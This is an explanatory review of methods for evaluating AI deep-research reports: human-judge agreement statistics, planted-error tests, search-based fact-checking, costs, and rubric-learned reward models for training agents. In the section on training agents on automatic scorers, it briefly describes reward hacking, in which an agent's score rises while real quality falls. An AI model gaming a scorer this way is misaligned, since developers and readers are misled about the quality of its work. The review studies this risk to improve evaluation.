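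The experts and the scoring method are the same in every row, yet the benchmark's agreement with the experts ranges from 43% to 84%. Each two-system row has only about 40 pairs if the researchers sampled the systems evenly, but a gap of 40 points is too large to be mainly chance. A developer could get an impressive validation figure by including a weak system. Buyers usually choose between good systems, and in those comparisons the benchmark was little better than guessing.

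High system-level figures from other benchmarks need the same caution. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and workplace research tasks, found a tau of 0.81 between its ranking of seven systems and people's, with only two of the 21 pairs in a different order. This is good evidence that the benchmark can rank those seven systems, but it doesn't show how often it picks the better of two reports.

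But report-level agreement can be much higher than 0.25. On 72 reports, the scores from *DRBench Pro* had a tau-b of 0.70 to 0.75 with the experts' average ratings. The benchmark and the experts used similar criteria, including breadth and depth.

### Judging one quality at a time

An overall preference doesn't show whether a benchmark measures any particular quality well. A reader may prefer a report with poor coverage because it is clearly written, and an accurate coverage score won't match that preference. Hwang and colleagues therefore also had experts judge each report separately on the four qualities that ScholarQA-CS2 scores. The experts flagged irrelevant passages, rated from 1 to 5 how fully the report covered what they expected, and checked the citations for five to eight central claims.

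They did this in two settings. In the "near-expert" setting, four of the experts chose questions within or close to their own fields. In the "deep-expert" setting, all five wrote new questions on topics they knew intimately, then judged the reports on those. This table shows how often the benchmark's score for a quality agreed with the experts' overall preference, and how often it agreed with their judgement of that same quality:

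| Benchmark score | Near-experts: overall preference | Near-experts: same quality | Deep experts: overall preference | Deep experts: same quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Coverage | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

Agreement improved most for coverage. The benchmark's coverage score agrees with experts reasonably often when they are asked about coverage, although it looks useless when compared with overall preferences. Agreement on citation precision didn't improve, possibly because the experts and the AI judge had picked different claims to check.

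In a follow-up, the researchers gave 15 scientists the same 80 claims the judge had assessed. The scientists agreed with the judge 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim, and 75% of the time on whether an individual citation did. In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the judge had accepted a claim that the scientist rejected. A developer could respond by making the judge stricter, a fix that would be hard to identify from overall preferences.

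### Why experts disagree

The benchmark's overall score matched near-experts' preferences 65.0% of the time and deep experts' preferences 57.3%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that AI judges can imitate a general researcher but not yet a specialist. This is plausible, since someone who has published on a topic may value a detail that a rubric omits.

The numbers are weak evidence for it, though. They come from 60 and 75 pairs, and the difference of 7.7 points is smaller than its standard error of about 8.4 points. The two settings also used different questions, and one of the systems differed because the researchers had lost access to Elicit. Losing Elicit, which had caused so much disagreement, should have raised agreement with the deep experts, so the true gap may be larger than 7.7 points. A better test would have specialists and general researchers judge the same reports.

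The experts also seemed to value different things. One expert's preferences mostly followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's depended much more on their ratings of whether the sources supported the claims. These results use at most 30 pairs per person, so some of the differences could be chance. Having each expert judge the same reports again a month later would show how much of the disagreement comes from inconsistency and how much from lasting differences in taste.

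If experts are merely inconsistent, averaging the judgments of more experts gives a better answer, but if they want different things, like the councillor and the depot manager, an average may suit neither. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that researchers should study disagreement between experts, not just treat it as a data-cleaning problem.

These results all come from five computer scientists. Doctors or lawyers might agree more or less than they did, and one unusual expert could noticeably shift the results.

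### A judge that agrees with people more than they agree with each other

The validation of DeepResearch Bench was more encouraging. Du and colleagues recruited more than 70 people with master's degrees and relevant expertise to score 200 reports, which four agents had written on the 50 Chinese tasks. Three of these experts scored each report. The experts agreed with each other on 68.4% of pairs of reports, and RACE, the benchmark's rubric-based method, agreed with them on 71.3%. Du and colleagues conclude that RACE evaluates reports reliably and accurately.

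It would be a mistake to set these figures beside those from ScholarQA-CS2 and conclude that RACE is the better method:

| | ScholarQA-CS2 | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200, in computer science | 50, in many fields |
| Systems | Six, several of similar quality | Four, in two clear groups |
| Experts' task | Rank three reports, with ties | Score each report |
| Experts per report | Two | Three |
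| Experts agree with each other | 55.0% | 68.4% |
| Automated score agrees with experts | 51.6% | 71.3% |

Numerical scores rarely tie, so DeepResearch Bench largely avoided the disagreements that ties caused in the other study. Its agents were also easier to tell apart. Google's and OpenAI's were well ahead of Perplexity's and Grok's, so four of the six pairings compared a stronger agent with a weaker one.

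Even within DeepResearch Bench, two agreement rates may not be comparable. According to Du and colleagues, the AI judge's 71.3% is its agreement with the average of three experts, while the 68.4% is agreement between individuals. An average varies less than one person's ratings, so it is easier to agree with. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, warns against treating such a result as evidence that the AI judge outperforms people.

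A simplified example shows how large the effect is. Suppose one report in each pair really is better, and each expert independently picks it 80% of the time. The agreement rates are then:

two experts: 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%

majority of three experts picks the better report: 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

a fourth expert and the majority: 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 73.8%

A judge exactly as good as one expert would therefore agree with the panel 74% of the time, although experts agree with each other only 68%of the time. On these assumptions, a judge that agrees with the panel 71.3% of the time picks the better report about 77% of the time, slightly less often than a single expert.

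However, the published percentages raise a doubt about the comparison. Four agents and 50 tasks give 300 pairs, but some of the figures for variants of RACE, such as 70.89%, are impossible with 300 pairs. All of them are possible with 900. Du and colleagues may have averaged three runs of the judge, or they may have compared it with each of the three experts separately. If they compared it with each expert, the comparison with 68.4% is fair after all, and the same model implies that the judge picks the better report about 86% of the time. That would make the judge better than one expert, rather than slightly worse.

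Researchers can avoid the problem by leaving out one person at a time and comparing both that person and the AI judge with everyone else. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) did this for judgements of which argument is more persuasive. People agreed with each other 56.0% of the time, and the AI judge agreed with the majority 72.0% of the time. Those two figures alone are weak evidence that the judge can replace a person. In 84.1% of the comparisons, the judge agreed with the remaining people at least as often as the excluded person did, which is much better evidence.

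In DeepResearch Bench, the system-level correlation with experts can't show that RACE's criteria and reference report are useful, though the report-level figures can. RACE's average scores for the four agents had a correlation of 0.995 with the experts' average scores. When Du and colleagues asked the judge model for a score without the criteria or reference report, the correlation was still 0.989, although agreement on pairs fell to 58.9%. Almost any sensible method will get a near-perfect correlation with four agents in two clear groups.

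Du and colleagues also calculated correlations within each task, but left out 13 of the 50 tasks because experts' scores for the same report varied more than average scores varied between reports. Leaving these tasks out is reasonable when testing whether a judge can match a clear consensus, but the experts had no such consensus on about a quarter of the tasks.

### Asking whether a score is reasonable

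People agree with an AI judge far more often if they see its answer first. In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested their research agent, DualGraph, on DeepResearch Bench. To validate the judge, they showed five annotators its score and reasoning on a total of 254 criteria across ten reports. The annotators marked each score "reasonable" or "unreasonable", and 97.5% of their 1,270 verdicts were "reasonable".

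This doesn't contradict the 71.3%, because the annotators answered a much easier question. Suppose the judge gives one bus report 7 for depth and another 8. A reader might find both scores reasonable but still prefer the first report, and might have accepted the scores if they were swapped. A judge could therefore get nearly everyone's approval and still rank close reports almost at random.

The annotators' agreement with each other is also less impressive than it seems, because they agreed that most scores were acceptable but hardly at all on which ones weren't. Shi and colleagues report 0.95 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic that stays high when almost all verdicts are the same. All five annotators approved 225 of the 254 scores. The other 29 drew only 32 objections in total, so at least 26 of them had a single objector. If the annotators had objected at random at the same rate, about 30 scores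 would have drawn an objection. Kappa calculated from these counts is at most 0.07.

Seeing the AI judge's reasons can also change people's minds. Hwang and colleagues showed experts the judge's view, with its reasons where available, in 151 cases where the two had disagreed about whether a passage was relevant. The experts insisted on their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Otherwise they switched to the judge's answer or called the difference subjective. Near-experts switched more often, while deep experts more often called it subjective. If the researchers had asked only whether the judge's answers were acceptable, most of these disagreements would have disappeared.

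Changing a judgment to agree with an AI isn't always a mistake. The specialists in *DeepFact* improved on their initial 60.8% accuracy after reading an AI checker's evidence, but the researchers could measure this only because they knew the correct answers. To learn anything similar from approval ratings, Shi and colleagues would need to include some deliberately wrong scores, with equally fluent reasons, and count how many the annotators approved.

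### AI judges against expert scores

In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges on texts averaging more than 9,000 tokens. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, combines six sets of expert judgements on research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing and other long texts. They ran each of eight judges in four ways: with a plain prompt, with a rubric, with a reference text, and with both a rubric and a reference text. The best combination of judge and method agreed with the experts 67.4% of the time on average, and the mean over all 32 combinations was 56.4%.

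On the expert scores from DeepResearch Bench, one of the six sets, the judges averaged 54.8% with a plain prompt and 70.8% with a rubric. This supports using written criteria, at least for those reports. But with a rubric, all eight judges, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.2, scored between 69% and 72%. The margin of error with 300 pairs is about five points, so these differences are too small to identify the best judge. GPT-4o-mini had the highest score on this set, 74.7%, when it received both a rubric and a reference, but it did poorly on most of the other sets.

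The researchers also collected 640 new research reports in Chinese and English, with their original tables, figures and layout. Two experts scored each report for logical structure, presentation and bias. On average, the judges agreed with these scores only 44.6% of the time. Much of the disagreement came from strict scoring. A judge that gave two reports the same score was marked wrong unless the experts had also tied them, and a refusal to answer counted as an error. With a plain prompt, Qwen3-Max agreed with the experts on 42.8% of pairs but had a tau of 0.27, which would correspond to about 63% agreement if there were no ties. So the judges weren't worse than chance, but they were far from reliable.

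In one case, a user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst whose molecular orientation was uncertain. The roughly 12,000-token answer covered the software's commands at length but had only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation, which was the point of the question. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. Chen and colleagues conclude that judges can mistake broad coverage for a real answer.

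Newer judges may do better. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 agreed with the human preference on 83.75% of the 80 pairs in *CompareDR* when shown both reports and asked to choose. Their much more elaborate method reached 86.25%, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. The scoring methods of the benchmarks that supplied the tasks agreed with the human preference 63.75% of the time. Those methods score each report separately and some used older judges, so the comparison doesn't show whether the newer model or the side-by-side format made the difference.

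The elaborate method picked the opposite winner in only four of the 80 pairs. Its only other errors were the seven pairs that people had called ties, none of which it recognised. It agreed with people less about individual qualities, ranging from 78.75% for reasoning to 58.75% for evidence. It therefore often chose the same report as people did but disagreed with them about which one had the better evidence.

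### What agreement can validate

Agreement with people can show that an automated score is a fair substitute for asking similar people the same question about similar reports. That may be enough for a developer who wants to know whether a new version is clearly better than the old one. The validation should use systems about as close in quality as the ones the developer needs to compare, and give results for individual reports as well as for systems.

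A good automated judge can have low agreement with human experts. If six out of ten experts prefer report A, a judge that always chooses A will agree with an individual expert 60% of the time, and no judge can do better. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) finds that when more than one rating is defensible, agreement on a single forced choice can be a poor way to select a judge. It recommends comparing the judge's whole distribution of answers with the human raters' distribution. In the example above, a good judge would express about 60% confidence in A.

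Agreement between readers and an automated judge can't show that a report is true, because both can miss the same errors. If most readers prefer a report on buses that gives an outdated price, a judge that also misses the error will agree with them. If the developer then makes the judge look up the current price and mark the report down, its agreement with the readers will fall, and anyone choosing a judge by agreement alone would go back to the old version.

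## Whether AI judges notice errors in reports

An evaluator can also test a judge without asking people what they prefer, by planting an error in a sound report and checking whether the score falls. In the bus report, the evaluator could change the current price of $900,000 to the outdated $700,000. The original should score higher than the altered version, even though the question has no single correct report.

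Automated scores often rank systems in roughly the same order as people do, as their supporters point out. Critics reply that a judge can do this by recognising generally good reports, and still miss a wrong price that ruins a city's budget. Both points can be true, because a system's average score covers many reports and a single error barely changes it.

### One error in a finished report

For *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) made 472 pairs, each with an original and a copy with one planted error. The error is in the final report in 200 pairs and in the log of the agent's reasoning and searches in the other 272. An example of an error in the log is a search that drops one of the user's conditions.

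An AI model planted each error by rewriting one passage of a report and leaving everything else unchanged. The seven types of error included wrong citations, invented facts, missing coverage and clumsy writing. Two people with graduate-level training then confirmed that the edited report had the intended error, that the original didn't, and that the edit had caused no other major problem.

An AI judge scored the two reports separately, and succeeded only if it gave the original a strictly higher score. These are the results for seven of the 14 judges:

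| Judge | Original report scored higher |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5% |

Even the best result was below 50%, but this isn't worse than chance because a tie counted as a failure. A judge that gave both reports the same score in 40% of pairs and guessed in the rest would succeed only 30% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash would have reached about 50% by guessing without ties, so it almost certainly gave most pairs identical scores.

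Ties are likely when a judge marks long reports in whole numbers. If it marks four qualities from 1 to 5, an error that deserves less than a full point on any of them leaves the total unchanged. A judge may therefore have noticed an error but considered it too small to deduct a point for. This would be reasonable for one clumsy paragraph, but identical scores would not help a city choose between two reports that differ only in the price they give for a bus.

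*Time to REFLECT* describes the judges as especially poor at verifying evidence, but in the final reports, evidence errors were no harder to detect than most others. Averaged over all 14 judges, the success rate was 29% for wrong citations, missing evidence and invented facts, compared with 26% for problems of relevance and coverage, 30% for bad writing and 39% for incoherence.

The newest models of late 2026 may do better than these judges. Scores for Google's models rose from 4.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 24.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a stronger model isn't always a better judge. GPT-5 mini scored higher than both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, but the margin of error is about seven points, so the order could be due to chance.

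### Marking one passage at a time

The researchers also had four of the judges score a single passage instead of the whole report. They tried both formats with and without a rubric, which here means a fixed list of qualities to mark separately. This table shows how often each judge succeeded:

| Judge | Whole report, one overall mark | Passage, one overall mark | Whole report, rubric | Passage, rubric |
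|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 25.4% | 14.5% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5% | 37.6% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.0% | 34.8% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.5% | 23.2% | 32.5% | 56.9% |

The combination helped Gemini 3.1 Pro most, raising its success rate from 12.5% to 56.9%. A developer who already uses a rubric could therefore detect more errors by also splitting the report into passages.

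Some of the improvement may only reflect fewer ties. A single mark from 1 to 5 can take five values, while the average of four such marks can take 17. Averaging would therefore produce fewer ties even for a judge that detected no errors, and some of the random differences between its scores would count as successes.

The passage format also gives the judge the altered passage directly. In ordinary use nobody knows which passage contains the error, so the judge has to score all of them, and random variation in the scores of sound passages could hide a small drop in the score of the flawed one. Judges were also better at noticing that a report had drifted off topic when they read the whole report.

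The most accurate set-ups showed the judge the original and the damaged version side by side and had it reason before answering, but cost more. Judges did worse when they had to pick out the original from among four to seven damaged versions. This matters to developers who generate several reports and keep the one with the highest score.

### Why the same judge can do well on whole reports

AI judges look far better when they compare reports by different agents. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had judges pick the better report in each of 160 pairs of similar-length reports. GPT-4.1 was right 91.9% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 81.9% of the time, but it succeeded on only 24.5% of the report pairs in *Time to REFLECT*.

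Reports from different agents vary in many ways, so a judge can miss several errors and still choose correctly based on other evidence. The judges in *DeepResearch RewardBench* also compared reports directly, which makes ties less likely. The answers counted as correct came from existing automated scores, including RACE, the rubric-based score in DeepResearch Bench. People removed only the cases where they completely disagreed with those scores, so the 81.9% partly measures how often one AI judge agrees with another.

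*RubricAtlas* (2026) shows the same contrast within one evaluation. Two AI judges without web access looked for flaws such as overstated conclusions and calculations that a reader couldn't check. On four of these flaws, the judges ranked the agents fairly similarly, with a Kendall's tau between 0.60 and 0.69, but they agreed little on individual questions, where their kappa never exceeded 0.29. One judge found uncheckable calculations in 32.9% of cases and the other in 13.0%, so the two judges would give a developer very different lists of reports to fix.

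### How a judge that searches works

An AI judge that only reads the report can't detect an outdated bus fare unless it already has the current one. Ben Avraham and colleagues argue that an evaluator should have capabilities similar to those of the agent it evaluates, including web search. Their framework, DREAM, uses search in three of its measures.

To assess *key-information coverage*, an agent researches the question before grading begins and turns the essential facts into yes-or-no questions. A plain AI judge then checks the report against this list. To assess *reasoning quality*, the agent writes difficult questions about the topic, with a plan for checking each answer. A second agent follows the plan, compares the report's reasoning with outside evidence and deducts points for gaps and unsupported conclusions.

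The *factuality* measure checks individual claims:

1. An AI model extracts the 30 claims that matter most to the question.
2. It writes neutral search queries for each claim. To check whether inflation fell to 2%, it searches for the current inflation rate, because a query containing "2%" would mostly find pages that agree.
3. It reads the results once for passages that support the claim and again for passages that contradict it.
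4. An AI judge weighs both sets and labels the claim supported, partially supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

The score leaves out the unverifiable claims:

factuality = (supported + 0.5 × partially supported) / (supported + partially supported + contradicted)

If a bus report has 18 supported claims, four partially supported, three contradicted and five unverifiable, it scores (18 + 2) / 25, or 80%. An error outside the 30 chosen claims does not affect the score.

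People who rated the criteria from 0 to 1 scored them higher when the agent could search. Coverage questions averaged 0.92 from the agent with search, 0.83 from the same agent without it, and 0.79 from a plain language model. The largest improvement was in whether someone could verify the answer.

### Outdated facts

Ben Avraham and colleagues ran three experiments to compare DREAM with the scores from DeepResearch Bench. In the first, they chose 20 questions whose answers change quickly, such as the legal status of TikTok in the US. A research agent wrote three reports on each question: one with information up to December 2025, one limited to what was available before January 2025, and one limited to what was available before January 2024. Counting which report scored higher on each question gives a clearer picture than the averages alone:

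| Measure | Current report | January 2025 report | January 2024 report | Current report beat January 2025 report | Current report beat January 2024 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE, comprehensiveness | 50.0 | 50.0 | 44.8 | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| RACE, insight | 50.5 | 48.8 | 41.7 | 13 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| DREAM, key-information coverage | 79.4 | 44.8 | 22.3 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

RACE's comprehensiveness scores were no better than chance at distinguishing a current report from one nearly a year out of date. On a question about the current pope, RACE gave the January 2025 report 53.8 and the current report 48.3, although a new pope had been elected in between. DREAM gave the older report a score of zero.

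The averages slightly understate RACE's performance. On the question about the US government's Bitcoin reserve, RACE gave the January 2025 report 79.2 and the current report only 48.3. Without that question, the January 2025 reports' average for comprehensiveness falls from 50.0 to 48.5. RACE also compresses differences near 50, so the oldest reports' score of 44.8 means they received roughly 81% of the reference reports' marks. DREAM's drop is still much larger.

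The difference comes from the criteria, as the TikTok question shows. One RACE criterion required the deadline by which TikTok's owner had to sell its US operations, and a report could satisfy it with an old date. DREAM checked whether the report gave the deadline as January 23, 2026. In effect, DREAM's criteria contain the answer, like those in Li and colleagues' DeepResearch Bench II, but the answer comes from the current web instead of an expert's article.

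Such a checklist was bound to penalise reports that couldn't contain recent facts, so the result is better evidence that RACE misses outdated information than that DREAM measures quality well. The checklist also goes out of date quickly. One item required the report to say that about a month remained before the deadline, which would have been wrong a few weeks later. An evaluator would need a new list for each round of testing and have to regrade old reports to compare them with new ones.

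### Bad reasoning and well-cited falsehoods

In the second experiment, the researchers wrote two reports on each of ten questions, using the same sources. One report was sound, and the other was just as fluent but contained faults such as circular arguments and cherry-picked evidence. The faulty reports scored about 9% lower on RACE and 40% lower on DREAM's measure of reasoning.

These percentages are on different scales. If the sound reports scored about 50 on RACE, a 9% drop would mean about 17% fewer marks, so the real gap between the two measures is probably smaller than it looks. But several faulty reports also scored higher on RACE than their sound versions, which the difference in scales can't explain.

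The third experiment used 15 pairs of claims instead of full reports. Each pair had a true claim and a false claim, each with a source that supported it. As the researchers replaced more true claims with false ones, DREAM's factuality score fell almost proportionally. The score from FACT, the citation check in DeepResearch Bench, stayed at about 100%.

FACT checks only citation support, so it could hardly have done anything else. The result also doesn't show that a judge needs to search to detect these falsehoods, because the experiment didn't include a plain judge without search. Many of the falsehoods were famous myths that a language model would probably reject from memory, including that the Earth is flat and that people use only 10% of their brains. The claim that about 46% of Bitcoin transactions involve illegal activity is closer to what a research agent might get wrong, because it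 comes from a real 2019 study and conflicts with newer data.

All three experiments are small, and Ben Avraham and colleagues were testing their own method on faults they had chosen. An independent group could make the comparison fairer by planting errors in full reports and giving the reports to DREAM, RACE and a strong judge with no tools.

### Evidence is not enough

AI judges can miss errors even when they have the evidence to catch them. In *GroundedGEO* (2026), a study of AI-generated search rankings, a judge given the evidence for each claim still accepted many unsupported claims. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) added increasing amounts of factual error to answers. Although the AI judges had a reference answer for comparison, their scores generally matched the amount of error less closely than the other techniques' scores did.

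Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested whether two AI models reviewing papers would notice errors that can be found without a search. He placed 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Something else in the same paper contradicted each error. For example, an abstract might claim a 2.5-fold speed-up while the results reported 2.25. An error counted as found only if a review identified both where it was and what was wrong.

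The models found 12.1% of the errors. Adding a one-sentence instruction to cross-check numbers and figures raised this to 22.2%, which still left more than three quarters undetected. Both models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and reviewing a paper differs from scoring a research report. Still, a judge that misses a contradiction within one document may also miss one between the report and a page it has found.

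Tools also don't reliably bring AI judges closer to human preferences. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared five agentic judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains on the preference-based ones. It calls for separate tests of how reliably judges seek evidence.

### Are planted errors a fair test?

Defenders of AI judges can object that planted errors are unusually hard to notice, since the AI editor in *Time to REFLECT* had to keep each change small, plausible and fluent. An agent that invents one statistic may well invent several, giving a judge more chances to notice one. If a judge has a 20% chance of noticing each error, and the chances are independent, it has a 67% chance of noticing at least one of five (1 − 0.8⁵).

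But natural errors can be subtle too. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) studied papers in which AI agents report their own experiments, and found that the typical error was a real number attached to the wrong thing, not an invented one. A bus report could make the same mistake by giving a bus's summer range as its winter range. A checker that only looked for the number on the cited page would find it and accept the claim.

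A badly made test can also make a good judge look poor. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a set of Turkish answers that were meant to be false, but 81% of them were conversational filler because of a fault in how the researchers generated them. One judge picked the right answer in 61% of cases before the researchers fixed the fault, and in all 80 cases afterward. *Time to REFLECT* is unlikely to have this problem because it included human review.

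Another precaution is to include harmless edits. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a study of AI-written research proposals, the researchers made three damaged copies of each proposal, each with a defect in a different respect. They matched every damaged copy with a "sham" copy that only reworded the same passage:

sensitivity = share of comparisons the original wins against the damaged copy − share it wins against the sham copy

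If the original beats the damaged copy in 55% of comparisons and the sham copy in 30%, only the 25-point difference is evidence that the judge noticed the damage. *Time to REFLECT* compares originals only with damaged copies. Adding sham copies would show how much of the improvement from rubrics and passages comes from fewer ties.

People miss errors too, including the specialists Huang and colleagues tested, so there is good reason not to expect perfection from an AI judge. But those specialists judged separate claims, so their results aren't comparable with the 47.5% for whole reports. The two people who reviewed the pairs in *Time to REFLECT* can't provide a human benchmark either, because the screen highlighted every change for them. A human benchmark would require giving people the reports without highlighting and measuring how often they score the original higher.

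### What searching costs

DREAM's developers acknowledge that it is slower and more expensive than a judge that only reads, but they don't give a price. The prices of other systems allow a rough comparison. Du and colleagues paid $0.13 per task for the judge in RACE. In another field, *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) puts an AI audit of one paper at about $0.25. Checking 30 claims at the prices of DeepFact-Eval, the searching checker that Huang and colleagues built, would cost far more:

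| Method | Cost per report | Cost for 100 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that only reads (RACE) | $0.13 | $13 |
| Search, with related claims checked in groups of ten | $6.30 | $630 |
| Search, with each claim checked separately | $34.80 | $3,480 |

Searching therefore costs roughly 50 to 270 times as much as reading. It is still cheap compared with human fact-checking, since $6.30 would pay for only about 12 minutes of an expert's time at $31 an hour. The checklist for key-information coverage should cost less per report, because the agent searches once per question and can use the same list for every system tested at that time.

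Wu and colleagues reduce the cost by having the judge read the report first and search selectively. The judge may request one check per criterion, and only if the answer could change the mark. It must quote the exact passage and say which fact is in doubt. With ten criteria, the judge can request at most ten checks instead of 30. Ten checks would cost $11.60 at the price of checking claims separately.

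This saves money by checking only the claims that look doubtful to the judge, but an outdated bus price may not look doubtful. For criteria that depend on evidence, Wu and colleagues therefore require the judge to have one representative claim checked even if none looks doubtful. An evaluator could also choose claims at random. Checking ten of 30 claims would catch a single false one only a third of the time, which is too unreliable for a councillor with one report. But over 100 reports with one false claim each, it would catch about 33, enough for a developer to estimate how often the agent makes false claims.

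## Automatic scorers as substitutes for people, and agents trained on them

Asking people is slow and checking every claim is expensive, so developers would like a program that predicts which reports readers will prefer. They also want it for training, where an agent writes thousands of practice reports, far more than people could read but not too many for an automatic scorer. In 2021, WebGPT's developers did a small version of this by using a reward model to choose the best of 64 answers.

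Supporters of automatic scorers think readers' preferences are regular enough for a model to learn. Sceptics reply that a scorer may learn only part of what readers want, and that training an agent on its scores makes this problem worse. The scorer may agree with readers about the reports that agents write today, but training pushes an agent towards whatever scores highest, including kinds of report that no reader has compared. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises while the quality it is supposed to measure falls.

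### Learning rubrics from readers' choices

A vote shows which report won but gives an agent little idea of what to change. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* therefore trains a model to write rubrics that reproduce people's votes:

1. The researchers generated questions and had agents write several reports on each. Human reviewers and an AI model removed the weak reports and kept the best two.
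2. Three experts compared each pair, and the majority decided. This produced 5,651 labelled pairs.
3. A model read only the question and wrote several candidate rubrics with weighted criteria.
4. An AI judge marked both reports from 1 to 10 on every criterion, and a program calculated a weighted average for each report.
5. A rubric earned +1 if the experts' choice had the higher average and −1 if it didn't. The reward also included an AI model's rating of the rubric and a penalty for bad formatting.

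Training made the model more likely to write the kind of rubric that earned a high reward. It can now write a rubric for a new question without any new votes. The researchers tested it on about 570 pairs that they had kept out of training, then used each type of rubric to train a research agent:

| Source of the rubrics | Agreement with experts' choice | Trained agent's score on DeepResearch Bench |
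|---|---|---|
| People, one generic rubric for all questions | 48.8% | 42.9 |
| GPT-5, one rubric per question | 60.8% | 43.4 |
| Model trained on preferences, one rubric per question | 65.7% | 49.3 |

The generic rubric was no better than chance. GPT-5 did about as well when it read both reports and chose one without a rubric (59.9%). The learned rubrics were clearly better than the generic one, but their lead over GPT-5's is only about 28 pairs.

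Two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs. The researchers treat this as a practical upper limit and conclude that their rubrics close most of the gap. But the rubrics were scored against the majority of three experts, which is easier to match than a single expert. If the experts were equally consistent on every pair, a perfect scorer would match the majority 92% of the time. The limit would fall to 71.4% only if the experts were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. The true limit is probably between the two, so the rubrics may still miss a good deal of what experts agree on.

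The votes also contain little information about accuracy. The reviewers had removed reports with evident factual errors before the experts saw them. This made the comparisons suitably difficult, but it left few cases in which an expert rejected a report for being wrong, so a model can't learn from these votes how much an error such as an outdated bus price should matter.

### From rubric to trained agent

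The agent learned from the rubrics by comparing its own attempts. For each question it wrote a group of reports, the judge scored them, and each report received an "advantage":

advantage = (report's score − group's average score) / group's standard deviation

Suppose four reports on electric buses score 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. The best has an advantage of about +1.4 and the worst about −1.4, so training makes the agent more likely to write like the best and less likely to write like the worst. If all four score 0.6, the agent learns nothing from the question.

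The agent scored 41.8 on DeepResearch Bench before training and 49.3 after. The benchmark compresses its scores, so the gain is larger than it looks. The agent's reports went from roughly 72% of the reference reports' marks to 97%. Training with GPT-5's rubrics raised this only to about 77%.

This difference is surprisingly large, since the two kinds of rubric were only five percentage points apart in predicting experts' choices. Perhaps small improvements in a scorer add up over many training steps. The learned rubrics may also happen to reward what DeepResearch Bench rewards, such as depth and comprehensiveness. The final score comes from an AI judge using AI-written criteria, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. Experts could find out by comparing the agent's reports from before and after training.

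### A predicted rating for everyday questions

*DailyReport* calculates a predicted user rating, from 1 (unhelpful) to 4 (perfect), from marks for the parts of each task instead of learning from votes. For each part, the person who wrote the task estimates how a user would rate a report that failed only on that part. In a report on buses, for example, depot charging is an essential part if a report that omits it would be useless, and noise is a minor part if a report that omits it would still be acceptable.

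An AI judge marks each part from 0 to 1 for following instructions, factuality and sound reasoning, and a formula combines the marks:

mark for a part = ½ × instructions × (factuality + reasoning)

A report that ignores the instruction gets zero for that part, however accurate the rest is. The program then applies thresholds. A report gets a 1 if it fails all the essential parts, and a 4 only if it gets full marks on every part.

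This design can change which agent looks better. Grok's research agent satisfied every criterion on more of the parts than Claude Opus 4.6 did (30.1% against 26.1%), but Claude's predicted rating was higher (2.79 against 2.48), presumably because it did better on the parts that mattered most. The highest rating was 2.89, for GPT-5.4 with search tools.

The predicted ratings agreed closely with ratings from real users, with a weighted kappa of 0.859. Weighted kappa is like Cohen's kappa but gives partial credit for near misses, such as a 3 against a 4. However, the users saw the results for the parts of each task as well as the report, and, as with DualGraph, seeing a judge's verdicts first makes agreement more likely. The 0.859 therefore supports the way *DailyReport* combines these results into a score. It is much weaker evidence that readers who see only the report would agree with the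 score, and it doesn't measure how often the better of two similar reports gets the higher score.

### The better of two, and four in order

Training needs a scorer that can rank several reports on the same question. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu and colleagues tested scorers on this task with 331 comparisons: 160 pairs, 138 sets of three and 33 sets of four. The reports in each comparison differed in length by no more than 10%, so a scorer couldn't succeed by choosing the longest.

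| Scorer | Better of two | Best of four | All four in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9% | 57.6% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.9% | 81.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 81.3% | 78.8% | 60.6% |
| Skywork reward model (8 billion parameters) | 68.1% | 66.7% | 30.3% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | 4.2% |

GPT-4.1's 33.3% is much better than chance, which is about 4% because four reports can be ordered in 24 ways. But it is a large drop from 91.9%, and a developer who chose a scorer by its results on pairs would have picked a poor one for ranking four reports. With only 33 sets of four, though, each figure in the last column has a margin of error of about 16 points.

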